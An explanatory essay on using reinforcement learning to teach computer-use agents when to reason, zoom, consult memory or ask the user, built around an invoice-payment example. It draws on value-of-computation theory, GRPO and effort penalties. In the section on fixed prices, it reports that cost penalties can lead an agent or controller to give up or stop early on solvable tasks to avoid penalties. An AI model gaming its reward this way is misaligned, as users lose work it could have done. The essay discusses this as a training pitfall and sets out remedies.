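# Learning when to think, look closer, retrieve memory and ask for help with reinforcement learning

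## The four choices and the background they need

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives an instruction and a screenshot, writes out its next click or keystroke, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Before each action, it can also reason in writing, enlarge part of the screen, search its records of earlier work, or ask the user a question. Each of these can prevent a mistake, but each takes extra time or effort. One way to train an agent to choose among them is reinforcement learning, which lets the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that led to good results.

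Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice in accounting software. The invoice is open and the Pay button is visible, but the total is in small grey type and the agent can't tell whether it is €1,360 or €1,860. The agent can type an amount and click Pay immediately, or it can do one of four things first. It can think, by adding up the invoice lines in writing to see which total fits. It can zoom in on the figure. It can retrieve from memory the bank account and payment reference it used for this supplier last month. It can also ask its user.

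These choices resolve different kinds of uncertainty. Zooming in shows whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but not which bank account the user prefers. The agent's notes from last month may include that preference. If a bill is €500 higher than usual, perhaps only the user knows whether the amount is right.

Task actions, such as clicks, keystrokes and the payment itself, change the outside world. Thinking, looking closer, retrieving and asking are meta-level actions, which change what the agent knows or believes but leave the invoice as it was. An unnecessary zoom wastes a moment, while a payment of the wrong amount may be hard to recover. The command lists of some commercial products already reflect part of this distinction. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for running a desktop with its Claude models, lists zoom as a separate command alongside clicking, typing and taking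 a screenshot.

### What each choice costs

Thinking uses tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Providers charge by the token, so longer reasoning costs more. It also adds latency, the time before the agent acts, because a model writes its tokens one after another.

Looking closer requires a tool call, usually another round trip to the model, and image tokens. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1920 × 1080 screenshot comes to 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. Its standard tier allows 1,568 per image and shrinks anything larger, in this case to roughly three quarters of the original width and height. Shrinking can make a small grey 8 look like a 3. A zoom sends the area around the total as a new image, with more pixels for each digit. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* puts a 1024 × 1024 image at 1,229 tokens, or about half a cent. Each further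 zoom adds to the cost. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the resources such agents use, cites one zooming method, RegionFocus, that added 66.8% average overhead to a run.

Retrieving from memory takes a search and uses tokens for whatever comes back. The result can also mislead, since last month's amount is probably wrong for this month. Asking uses hardly any tokens, but it takes a person's attention, and the agent may wait an hour for the reply. For payments, many developers will not want to let the agent choose whether to ask, and Anthropic recommends having a human confirm financial transactions.

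The context is everything the model receives when it produces its next step, and tokens that enter it tend to stay there. Anthropic's *Vision* guide notes that each request in an agent's run resends the full conversation history. An image taken at step 5 of a 30-step task therefore goes to the model another 25 times unless the developer prunes it, though caching can lower the charge.

If effort always paid, the agent could simply spend as much as possible at every step. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed dozens of agent configurations on identical machines and found that it does not. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on which several recent models report scores above the human reference of 72.4%, and its longer and harder successor, OSWorld2. On OSWorld, the model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium reasoning effort, but the medium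 setting took 250 seconds per task where low took 127, and cost about twice as much. On OSWorld2 the same step up from low to medium raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%. A further step to high added 0.2 percentage points for 49% more time and 72% more money. (Too little reasoning can be slow as well: an earlier Gemini model finished sooner on medium than on low, where it kept repeating actions that had failed.)

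In these experiments, a developer fixes the effort for a whole run. The results show that the useful amount of effort depends on the task, but they do not establish that an agent choosing its effort step by step would do better. Steps within a single invoice also differ, since opening the right menu needs little thought but entering the total deserves a second look. Ideally, an agent would weigh the value of computation at each step, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the time and computation used.

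### Where the formulation comes from

The four choices appear together in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, an April 2026 survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the windows, menus and buttons people use to control software. As a direction for research, Hu and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning could teach an agent when to think, look closer, retrieve from memory or ask for help. They also propose that a mature agent should optimise its use of "attention, latency, and reasoning budget" along with the task reward.

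They give three reasons. First, explicit reasoning can improve planning but worsen grounding, which is finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Second, success on long tasks depends on learning to compress and retrieve memory rather than on ever longer contexts. Third, open environments mix a lot of routine with rare, high-stakes decisions.

The proposal takes up a few sentences of a long survey and comes with no algorithm or experiment. Hu and colleagues can point to systems reviewed earlier in the survey to support the choices to think, look closer and retrieve memory, but their argument for asking for help relies mostly on rare, high-stakes decisions.

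### What the agent sees and how it picks an action

The screen shows only part of the situation. For example, a page may still read "unpaid" after a colleague has paid the invoice and the database has been updated. Hu and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the environment has a state $s_t$, which includes files, databases and network conditions. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, typically a screenshot, and has to act on that and its past observations and actions.

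Bai and colleagues write the agent's side of the loop compactly:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $m_t$ is the context or memory that the agent has kept, and $a_t$ is the next action. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action at random according to those probabilities. A zoom produces a better $o_t$, and thinking, a lookup or the user's answer adds to $m_t$, but none of these steps itself pays the invoice.

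In a language-model agent, the policy is the model. The model writes both reasoning and click commands token by token, so one policy can in principle cover both, and whether it thinks depends on which tokens it is likely to write first. Many agents never make that choice. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that writes a reasoning trace before every action, even a trivial click. The agent also keeps only the five most recent screenshots, so anything older is available only if it is in the compressed text history. To show that a method chooses well, researchers have to compare it with the same agent using fixed effort at every step, and the method has to do better.

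A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. A reward is the number that scores the rollout, commonly 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. Hu and colleagues say a typical rollout has 50 to 200 steps, so a single number has to serve as feedback on many decisions.

### Why copying people is not enough

An alternative to trial and error is imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the next action in recordings of people doing the work. These recordings don't show when extra effort would have been worthwhile for this particular agent, because they contain only what the demonstrator did.

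In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one of the large collections of this kind, with 22,625 desktop tasks averaging 18.6 steps. Their software records screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen. It can't record what people think or when they look closer, as when a bookkeeper leans towards the monitor to check a digit. Models trained directly on pairs of screen and action had a 4.4% success rate on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write reasoning for the recorded steps, and their largest model eventually reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The added reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, because the mixture of training data and several other things also changed. Every step that survived their filtering includes this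 reasoning, so a model trained on the data learns how to reason about a step but gets no examples of when to skip the reasoning.

A deeper problem arises when the demonstrator knows more than the agent. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold, worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, worth −100. The agent may listen for the tiger before opening a door, which subtracts 1 from its reward. In the simplest version, listening always reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows this goes straight to the gold, so the demonstrations contain no listening. To an imitator without that knowledge, the expert seems to pick doors at random. Copying this earns $-45\gamma$ on average, where −45 is halfway between 10 and −100, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that shrinks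 later rewards. An agent that listens first earns $10\gamma - 1$.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a milder case. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with its goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student averages over the episodes in which the teacher went left and those in which it went right, so it steps in either direction with equal probability until it comes within sight of an end. Picking one end and walking there would be much better, but the teacher has no reason to demonstrate a search because it can already see the goal.

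The invoice agent is in the same position. A bookkeeper who remembers that this supplier charges €1,860 types the number and clicks Pay, so an agent that copies the bookkeeper learns to click without looking. Vuorio and colleagues address this by inferring the expert's goals from the demonstrations and adding, by hand, an assumption about how much exploration should count against the agent. They have to assume this because the demonstrations don't show it.

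Imitation is also weak on long tasks, because one wrong click can take the agent to a screen that no demonstrator visited, where further errors are more likely. Hu and colleagues note that with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step over $H$ steps, the expected number of mistakes grows like $H\varepsilon$, but the worst-case loss can grow like $H^2\varepsilon$. Demonstrations are still useful, since learning from nothing would be slow and dangerous in real software. The strongest systems Hu and colleagues review mostly start from recorded data and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

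### GRPO on a group of four

Reinforcement learning gets its information from the agent's own attempts. If zooming helps this agent on this invoice, rollouts with a zoom will tend to score higher than rollouts without one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns that comparison into a training signal. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, scores each with a reward $r_i$, and computes for each an advantage:

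$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $\text{std}(r)$ is their standard deviation. A rollout's advantage is therefore positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Older methods usually train a second model to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which can save a lot of memory.

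Suppose the agent makes four attempts in a practice copy of the accounting software, where the correct total is €1,860.

| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicked at once, paid €1,360 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Reasoned at length about the due date, paid €1,360 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Zoomed in on the total, paid €1,860 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | Looked up last month's payment and copied its amount | 0 | −0.58 |

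The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so rollout 3 gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and the others get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of rollout 3 more probable and those of the other three less probable, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point.

Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G - 1$ in place of $G$, which would change 1.73 to 1.5 here. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every numerator is zero and the group provides no learning signal. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias, giving extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts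 end the same way. Some researchers propose omitting the division, but then a rare success on a hard task, possibly the most instructive event in the batch, counts for less.

The main limitation for the four choices is that standard GRPO with a single final reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If rollout 3 also included a pointless detour through the wrong menu, the update strengthens the detour along with the zoom. Over many groups such accidents should roughly cancel, since detours occur in failed rollouts too. The comparison also depends on the rollouts making different choices. If none of the four had included a zoom, no advantage could have favoured zooming, and a policy that has stopped trying an option may never learn that it was useful. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the policy always makes the same choice.

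The reward in the table also depends only on success. A rollout that zoomed in five times, or asked the user three questions before paying €1,860, would have earned the same 1 as rollout 3. To discourage unnecessary effort, the designer has to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token, second, tool call or question.

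## When one more thought, look, lookup or question is worth its cost

A penalty on effort only helps if the agent can tell when an extra step is worth taking. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information. His example was a construction company that bids for a contract and could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. The value of that information is the company's expected profit if it sees the rival bid before setting its own, minus its expected profit if it bids without that knowledge. Information that couldn't change the decision is therefore worth nothing. If the invoice agent would pay €1,860 whatever a zoom showed, zooming in has no value.

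The same reasoning applies to thinking, even though thinking brings in no outside facts. An agent that adds up the invoice lines may change its belief about the total and so pay a different amount. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation in 1968 and that I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into rational metareasoning, a theory that treats each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit.

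### The formula and the stopping rule

Let $b$ be the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to whatever it is unsure about, and let $U(a)$ be the payoff from task action $a$. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the value of a computation $c$ in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b']\Big] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \text{cost}(c)$$

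Here $b'$ is the belief the agent will hold after the computation. The agent can't know this belief in advance, so the formula averages over the possibilities. The agent picks the computation with the highest value, or stops and acts if none has a positive value.

Written this way, the formula treats the computation as the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald's full definition also covers what the agent might do next, such as asking the user when a zoom turns out to be inconclusive. Hay and colleagues express this as a Markov decision process about deliberation itself. Its states are beliefs (strictly, the results of all computations so far, which fix the belief). Its actions are the available computations, plus one that stops deliberation. Each computation earns a reward of minus its cost, and stopping earns the expected payoff of the task action that then looks best. The value of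 a belief under the best possible policy is

$$V^*(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b],\ \max_c \big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(b')] - \text{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}$$

The left-hand term is the value of acting now, and the right-hand term is the value of running a computation, taking the penalty for it, and then facing the same choice again with a new belief.

Hay and colleagues had simulated game moves in mind, but the mathematics doesn't depend on where the evidence comes from. A zoom, a memory lookup or a question to the user can stand in for $c$, because each changes the belief at a cost. Psychologists have used the same construction for people. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews models of how people choose strategies, plan and search their memory. In the memory model, people use the feeling of knowing an answer to judge whether it is worth searching for longer.

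### Two accounts

Suppose the invoice agent is 70% sure that the supplier uses account A, and the only alternative is account B. A correct payment gives a reward of 1. Looking closer at a blurred scan gives the right answer 90% of the time and reduces the reward by 0.05. A second look would repeat any mistake, so the agent is allowed only one. Asking the user always gives the right answer and reduces the reward by 0.40.

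| Plan | Wrong payment is worth 0 | Wrong payment costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay account A now | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Look, then pay the account the look indicates | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Ask at once | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Look, and ask only if the look indicates B | 0.78 | 0.66 |

If a wrong payment is worth 0, paying now has an expected value of 0.70, because it succeeds 70% of the time. Looking first and following the result succeeds 90% of the time, which gives 0.85 after subtracting 0.05 for looking. That is 0.15 better than paying now. Asking gives 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which is 0.10 worse than paying now, so the agent should look and then pay.

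If the penalty for a wrong payment is 4, paying now is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.50, and looking first is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.45. Asking is still worth 0.60 because it rules out a wrong payment.

The combined plan is to look first, then pay A if the look indicates A and ask if it indicates B. The look indicates A in 66% of cases: 63% in which A is right and 3% in which B is right and the look is mistaken. Paying A in these cases contributes 0.63 × 1 − 0.03 × 4 = 0.51. In the other 34% of cases, the look indicates B. The agent then asks, which is worth 0.60, because it is only 79% sure of B and paying B would be worth about −0.03. Asking therefore contributes 0.34 × 0.60 = 0.204. After subtracting 0.05 for the look, the plan is worth 0.664.

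The best plan differs between the two columns, although the agent's eyesight and beliefs are the same in both. If $L$ is the loss from a wrong payment, the best plan is to look and then pay when $L$ is below about 0.94. When $L$ is between about 0.94 and 6.1, the best plan is to look and ask only if there is a contradiction. Above that, it is best to ask immediately. A threshold on confidence alone could not reproduce these changes, because the agent is 70% sure throughout.

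When the loss is 4, the one-step formula misses the best plan, which is to look first and ask only if the result is unfavorable. The formula gives the look a value of 0.45 − (−0.50) = 0.95 and the question a value of 0.60 − (−0.50) = 1.10, so an agent using it asks at once and gets 0.60. The best plan gets 0.66, and the user has to answer a question on 34% of such invoices rather than all of them.

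### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Working out every plan takes a few lines with two accounts and one look, but the number of plans grows very quickly with more options because each result can call for a different next step. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* illustrates this with a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first site has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. The second has silver, worth 3, and the third has copper, worth 2, each with probability 1/2. Not digging is worth 1. Testing for silver takes three units of time and the other tests take two. With five units available, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because only gold is worth more. Otherwise, it should test for copper.

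Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing just the first test in problems of this kind is NP-hard, even when each option has at most one test and every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. Roughly, this means that every known method that solves all cases can take impractically long on large problems. A computer-use agent's position is closer to that of an agent that must choose tests to work out what state the world is in. The general version of that problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still.

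Giving each computation a fixed score and always choosing the highest doesn't work either, because the value of a computation depends on what else the agent could do. Hay and colleagues describe a risky option that pays 1.5 or −1.5, a safer one that pays 0.25 or 1.75, and a third whose payoff is known. Inspecting either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If the known payoff is 0, the agent should inspect the risky option first, but if the known payoff is 1, it should start with the safer one.

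Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the low-stakes invoice case, perfect information would add 0.30 and each look costs 0.05, so the best policy takes at most six looks on average, even if every look gives fresh evidence. The bound applies only to the average, and when evidence can cancel out and return the agent to its starting belief, an optimal agent will occasionally continue for a very long time.

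### What looking one step ahead gives up

The usual approximation, which the one-step formula uses, is to value each computation as if it were the last. Researchers call this myopic or meta-greedy. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the assumption does not hold in general, but it worked well in Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

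The myopic rule tends to stop too early because it considers only one look at a time, and looks may be worthwhile only in combination. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of account A, a wrong payment is worth 0, and each look is an independent check that is 90% accurate and costs 0.01. One look can't change the decision, since A would still be more likely (about 68%) even if the look indicated B. Under the rule, a look is therefore worth −0.01, and the agent pays A without looking. But two looks that both indicated B would make B much more likely than A. If the agent looks once, and looks again only when the first look indicates B, the information adds 0.031 to the expected payoff and costs 0.011 on average.

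Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule favours some further computation, so does the optimal policy, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. The rule may still choose the wrong computation, as in the high-stakes invoice case. It is exact if each further computation helps less than the one before, but real problems often have a setup phase in which computation brings no benefit. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that improves its delivery routes overnight. With five hours of computing it can save at most 2.5, by splitting the time between two cities, but with six hours it can save 4 by spending them all on a third city. Written reasoning may behave similarly if an agent has to finish adding up an invoice before the sum is useful.

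Another approach is to bound how much later computations could add. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, imagine two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. You choose a room and then open one box. The rooms are equally good if you have to open it blind, but the room with five is better if you can peek into the boxes first, because you can pick the fullest of five boxes instead of two. Assuming no further information gives a lower bound on the value of a choice, and assuming perfect information later gives an upper bound. For an agent that can run a few more computations, the value lies between these bounds.

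### Who decides how long to decide?

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. In principle, the agent should then decide whether that extra thought is worthwhile, and so on. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount. A fuller description adds choosing a method for choosing the amount, a still fuller one adds choosing how to choose the method, and there is no obvious place to stop. Some theorists prove that this series of problems converges to a limit, and they call an action rational if it follows from the solution at that limit. Thorstad objects that as the descriptions get fuller, the problems look less and less like anything a limited agent faces.

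The same difficulty arises in practice. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, notes that for a general class of problems, choosing computations optimally is harder than the planning it is supposed to help. With a good planner, perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none, because it would use more computation to reach the same solution. A little metareasoning can still do better than either. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) abandons metareasoning as a model of limited agents because of the regress.

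I find the reply from Russell and Subramanian more useful.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging the agent's program as a whole instead of each deliberation. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on average on its hardware and in its environment. The designer can search for that program in advance, and the agent then follows it without justifying each thought. Training a policy fits this description well, since the compute-heavy search happens before the agent sees a real invoice.

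### Learning to select computations

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, tried this on small problems where they could often calculate the best answer for comparison. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation from quantities that are easier to obtain:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1 \text{VOI}_1 + w_2 \text{VPI} + w_3 \text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4 \text{cost}$$

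$\text{VOI}_1$ is the gain from doing one computation and then acting, before subtracting the computation's cost. $\text{VPI}$ is the gain from learning everything, and $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the gain from learning everything relevant to the option under consideration. The first three weights add up to 1, so the estimated benefit falls between $\text{VOI}_1$ and $\text{VPI}$. In the high-stakes invoice case, those values are 1.00 and 1.50, and the best plan improves the payment decision by 1.35 before costs. The method tries different sets of weights, measures the average reward each set earns, and uses the results to pick the next set.

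In the simplest test, an agent gathers noisy evidence for a yes-or-no prediction and decides when to stop. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the optimum at every penalty for gathering more evidence, and on average did 20.3% better than the myopic rule. In the second test, the agent simulates two to five options before choosing one. In the third, it plans a path through a branching tree.

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning, per step |
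|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered rule, which looks further ahead but only at computations about one option | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Always deliberate as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |
| Deep Q-network, a general reinforcement learning method | 0.58 | not tested |

The optimum for choosing among options was 0.660. For planning, Callaway and colleagues could compute the optimum only for the two smallest tree sizes, where the learned policy reached 98.4% of it. The deep Q-network did worse than the learned policy despite training on more than five times as many episodes, so most of the learned policy's advantage probably came from the hand-designed quantities.

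They also tested whether the time spent choosing computations is worthwhile. In the test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy did better than spreading simulations evenly, even after a generous allowance for its own running time. Choosing a simulation takes milliseconds and running it can take hours, so the time spent choosing matters little here. It matters much more for an agent deciding whether to write twenty more tokens. The method also needs an exact model of how each computation changes the agent's beliefs, which nobody has for a language model reading a screen.

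### From beliefs to tokens

De Sabbata and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2024 by treating a written chain of reasoning as the computation. During training they knew the correct answer $y$ to each question $x$, so they could measure how much a chain $z$ helped:

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \, l(z)$$

The first two terms give how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer. The last term is a penalty of $\gamma$ for each token of reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model already gives the correct answer 80% probability, even reasoning that raises it to 100% gains only 0.22, so the penalty for a long chain probably exceeds the gain.

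De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four reasoning chains for each training question, kept those that scored above the average for that question, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They repeated this for five rounds, using questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains on chains leading to correct answers regardless of length. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their method produced an average of 146 tokens, compared with 215 for STaR, and its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it produced 171 tokens, compared with 223, and its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 47.4%. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so the evidence for the reduction in tokens is stronger than the evidence for a gain in accuracy.

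A model could also save tokens by reasoning less about everything. To test for this, De Sabbata and colleagues separated questions the base model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. All the methods produced shorter chains on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but the difference was larger with their reward, up to 50.3% on the smaller model. The experiment used small models answering one question at a time, with no zooms, lookups or users to ask.

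### What reinforcement learning replaces

An agent trained with GRPO doesn't need to calculate the value of a computation or be given the 70% and 90% figures. Suppose it handles many invoices like the low-stakes one, sometimes looking first and sometimes paying at once, and the reward subtracts 0.05 for each look. Rollouts with a look will have an average reward of 0.85, and those without one 0.70. The difference of 0.15 is the value the formula gives for looking, and because it is positive, the agent learns to look more often.

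This comparison is noisy because each payment either succeeds or fails. It would take roughly fifty rollouts of each kind for a gap of 0.15 to be twice its standard error. What the agent learns also depends on how it currently uses the result. If it zooms in but still pays according to its first guess, rollouts with a zoom average 0.65 and training discourages zooming, even though an agent that made better use of the result would benefit from it.

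*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) proves a related result. In its model, a thought changes the agent's internal state but not the world. A step of policy improvement introduces a thought only if the existing policy would do better from the new internal state. The paper's example is a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end, where the starting policy walks towards the reward in one internal state and away from it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch internal state before walking. After ten rounds, it walks right without thinking, because the policy now contains the correct action and thinking only delays the reward.

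Hanna and Corrado assume that the agent can see everything relevant about the world. That assumption fails for looking, retrieving and asking, which bring in facts the agent lacks. With practice, an agent may no longer need to add up an invoice, but it still has to find out which account a new supplier uses.

Some recent systems still make the choice explicit. *When to Plan* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate controller that either reacts at once or picks a plan of a certain length, accounting for the time each option takes. *DeepJEPA* (2026) stays closer to the formula. It is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and can refine each prediction up to four times. A small part of the network learns to predict how much another refinement would reduce the error, and refinement continues only while the predicted reduction exceeds a threshold.

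Language models can reason their way out of a correct answer. The classical theory doesn't allow for this, because it also assumes an ideal reasoner, who can ignore a useless result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of extra computation by running an agent's default action and its reconsidered action from the same saved state, then tested whether the model's uncertainty predicted a benefit. On the fact-checking task FEVER, the correlation between uncertainty and benefit was +0.43 for Llama 3.1 and −0.16 for Phi-3.5. In environments where such signals were strong, using them in the wrong direction lowered success rates by 23 to 37 percentage points.

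Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can be uncertain for two reasons. It may have several workable options, in which case comparing them helps, or it may lack the evidence to choose, in which case more reasoning can make it more confused. An agent unsure about a blurred account number lacks evidence, so it would do better to zoom in or ask than to keep thinking.

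## Training with a price or a budget on effort

Before an agent can learn when it is worth thinking, looking closer, retrieving memory or asking for help, its designer has to decide how to penalize effort. The designer can subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of effort, shrink the reward slightly with each token, or set a limit on effort and let the training procedure find a penalty that enforces it.

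### A fixed price

The simplest objective is task success minus the price times the cost:

$$R = r - \lambda C$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the effort used, and $\lambda$ is the price of effort. At a price of 0.00001 per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The designer picks $\lambda$, which assumes that the designer knows how much a token must raise the chance of success to justify using it.

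The size of the penalty often varies with the kind of work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, lists different tool-call penalties for knowledge work and search. In knowledge work the penalty applies to every rollout, but in search and general tool use it applies only to correct ones.

Penalizing failed rollouts for the tokens they use can teach an agent to give up on tasks it could still learn. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens and the agent currently solves it 5% of the time. Trying gives an average reward of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, while giving up at once gives 0. Giving up would be sensible if the agent could never improve, but early in training a low success rate may only mean that it hasn't learned the task yet. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same incentive in a controller that manages another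 model's reasoning. If the reward simply penalizes exceeding the budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by stopping on questions it hasn't solved. The proposed reward therefore also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

Another remedy is to penalize length only in successful rollouts. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, subtracts $\alpha \ln(n/N)$ from the reward of a successful rollout that uses $n$ tokens, if $n$ exceeds a threshold $N$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge computer programs, penalizes a long success only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, so a rare solution to a hard problem is not penalized. In a comparison run with the penalty always on, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, but one measure of success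 also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%.

Some developers give users some control over effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that accepts a numerical effort level, which the public service offers as low (50), high (75) and max (100). Accuracy on hard reasoning and software tasks rose with the effort level, and most of the gain came between low and moderate effort.

### A discount

A discount multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each of the $K$ reasoning tokens:

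$$R = \gamma^{K} r$$

A failure earns 0 however long it is, so a discount puts no direct pressure on failed rollouts. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show what it does to successes. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful rollouts take $L$ tokens on average, then for $\gamma$ close to 1 its expected reward is roughly

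$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)L\big)$$

This is close to a fixed price of $1-\gamma$ per token that only successes pay.

The designer has to choose $\gamma$, and a small difference in its value can change which policy training favours. Suppose an agent can succeed 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens or 85% of the time with 2,000. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the short option has an expected discounted reward of 0.80 × 0.905 = 0.724 and the long one 0.85 × 0.819 = 0.696, so training favours the less accurate policy. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, the values are 0.792 and 0.833, so training favours the more accurate one.

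Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold below 1 such that any discount factor between it and 1 favors the shortest of the most accurate policies. The threshold depends on the task and the available policies, so the designer can't look it up. In their experiments on school and competition mathematics, discounted training shortened answers substantially and matched the accuracy of undiscounted training. They discounted only the correctness reward and counted only reasoning tokens, so the model had no incentive to drop required formatting.

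### A limit and a multiplier

With a constraint, the designer chooses how much effort the agent may use and leaves the exchange rate to the algorithm. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, write this as

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[L] \le B$$

where $L$ is the length of a response and $B$ is the limit on average length, chosen to suit the latency and computing power available. This assumes that the designer knows what is affordable, which is often easier to know than the value of a token.

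The standard solution uses a Lagrange multiplier, a price that the algorithm adjusts during training. The reward becomes $r - \lambda \max(L/B - 1,\ 0)$, and after each batch of rollouts with average length $\bar{L}$, the multiplier changes:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\frac{\bar{L} - B}{B}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the algorithm clips the result to between 0 and a ceiling $\Lambda$. With $B$ = 2,000 and $\eta$ = 0.01, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises the price by 0.005, and one that averages 1,600 lowers it by 0.002. If the policy stays within the limit, the price falls to zero and ordinary training resumes.

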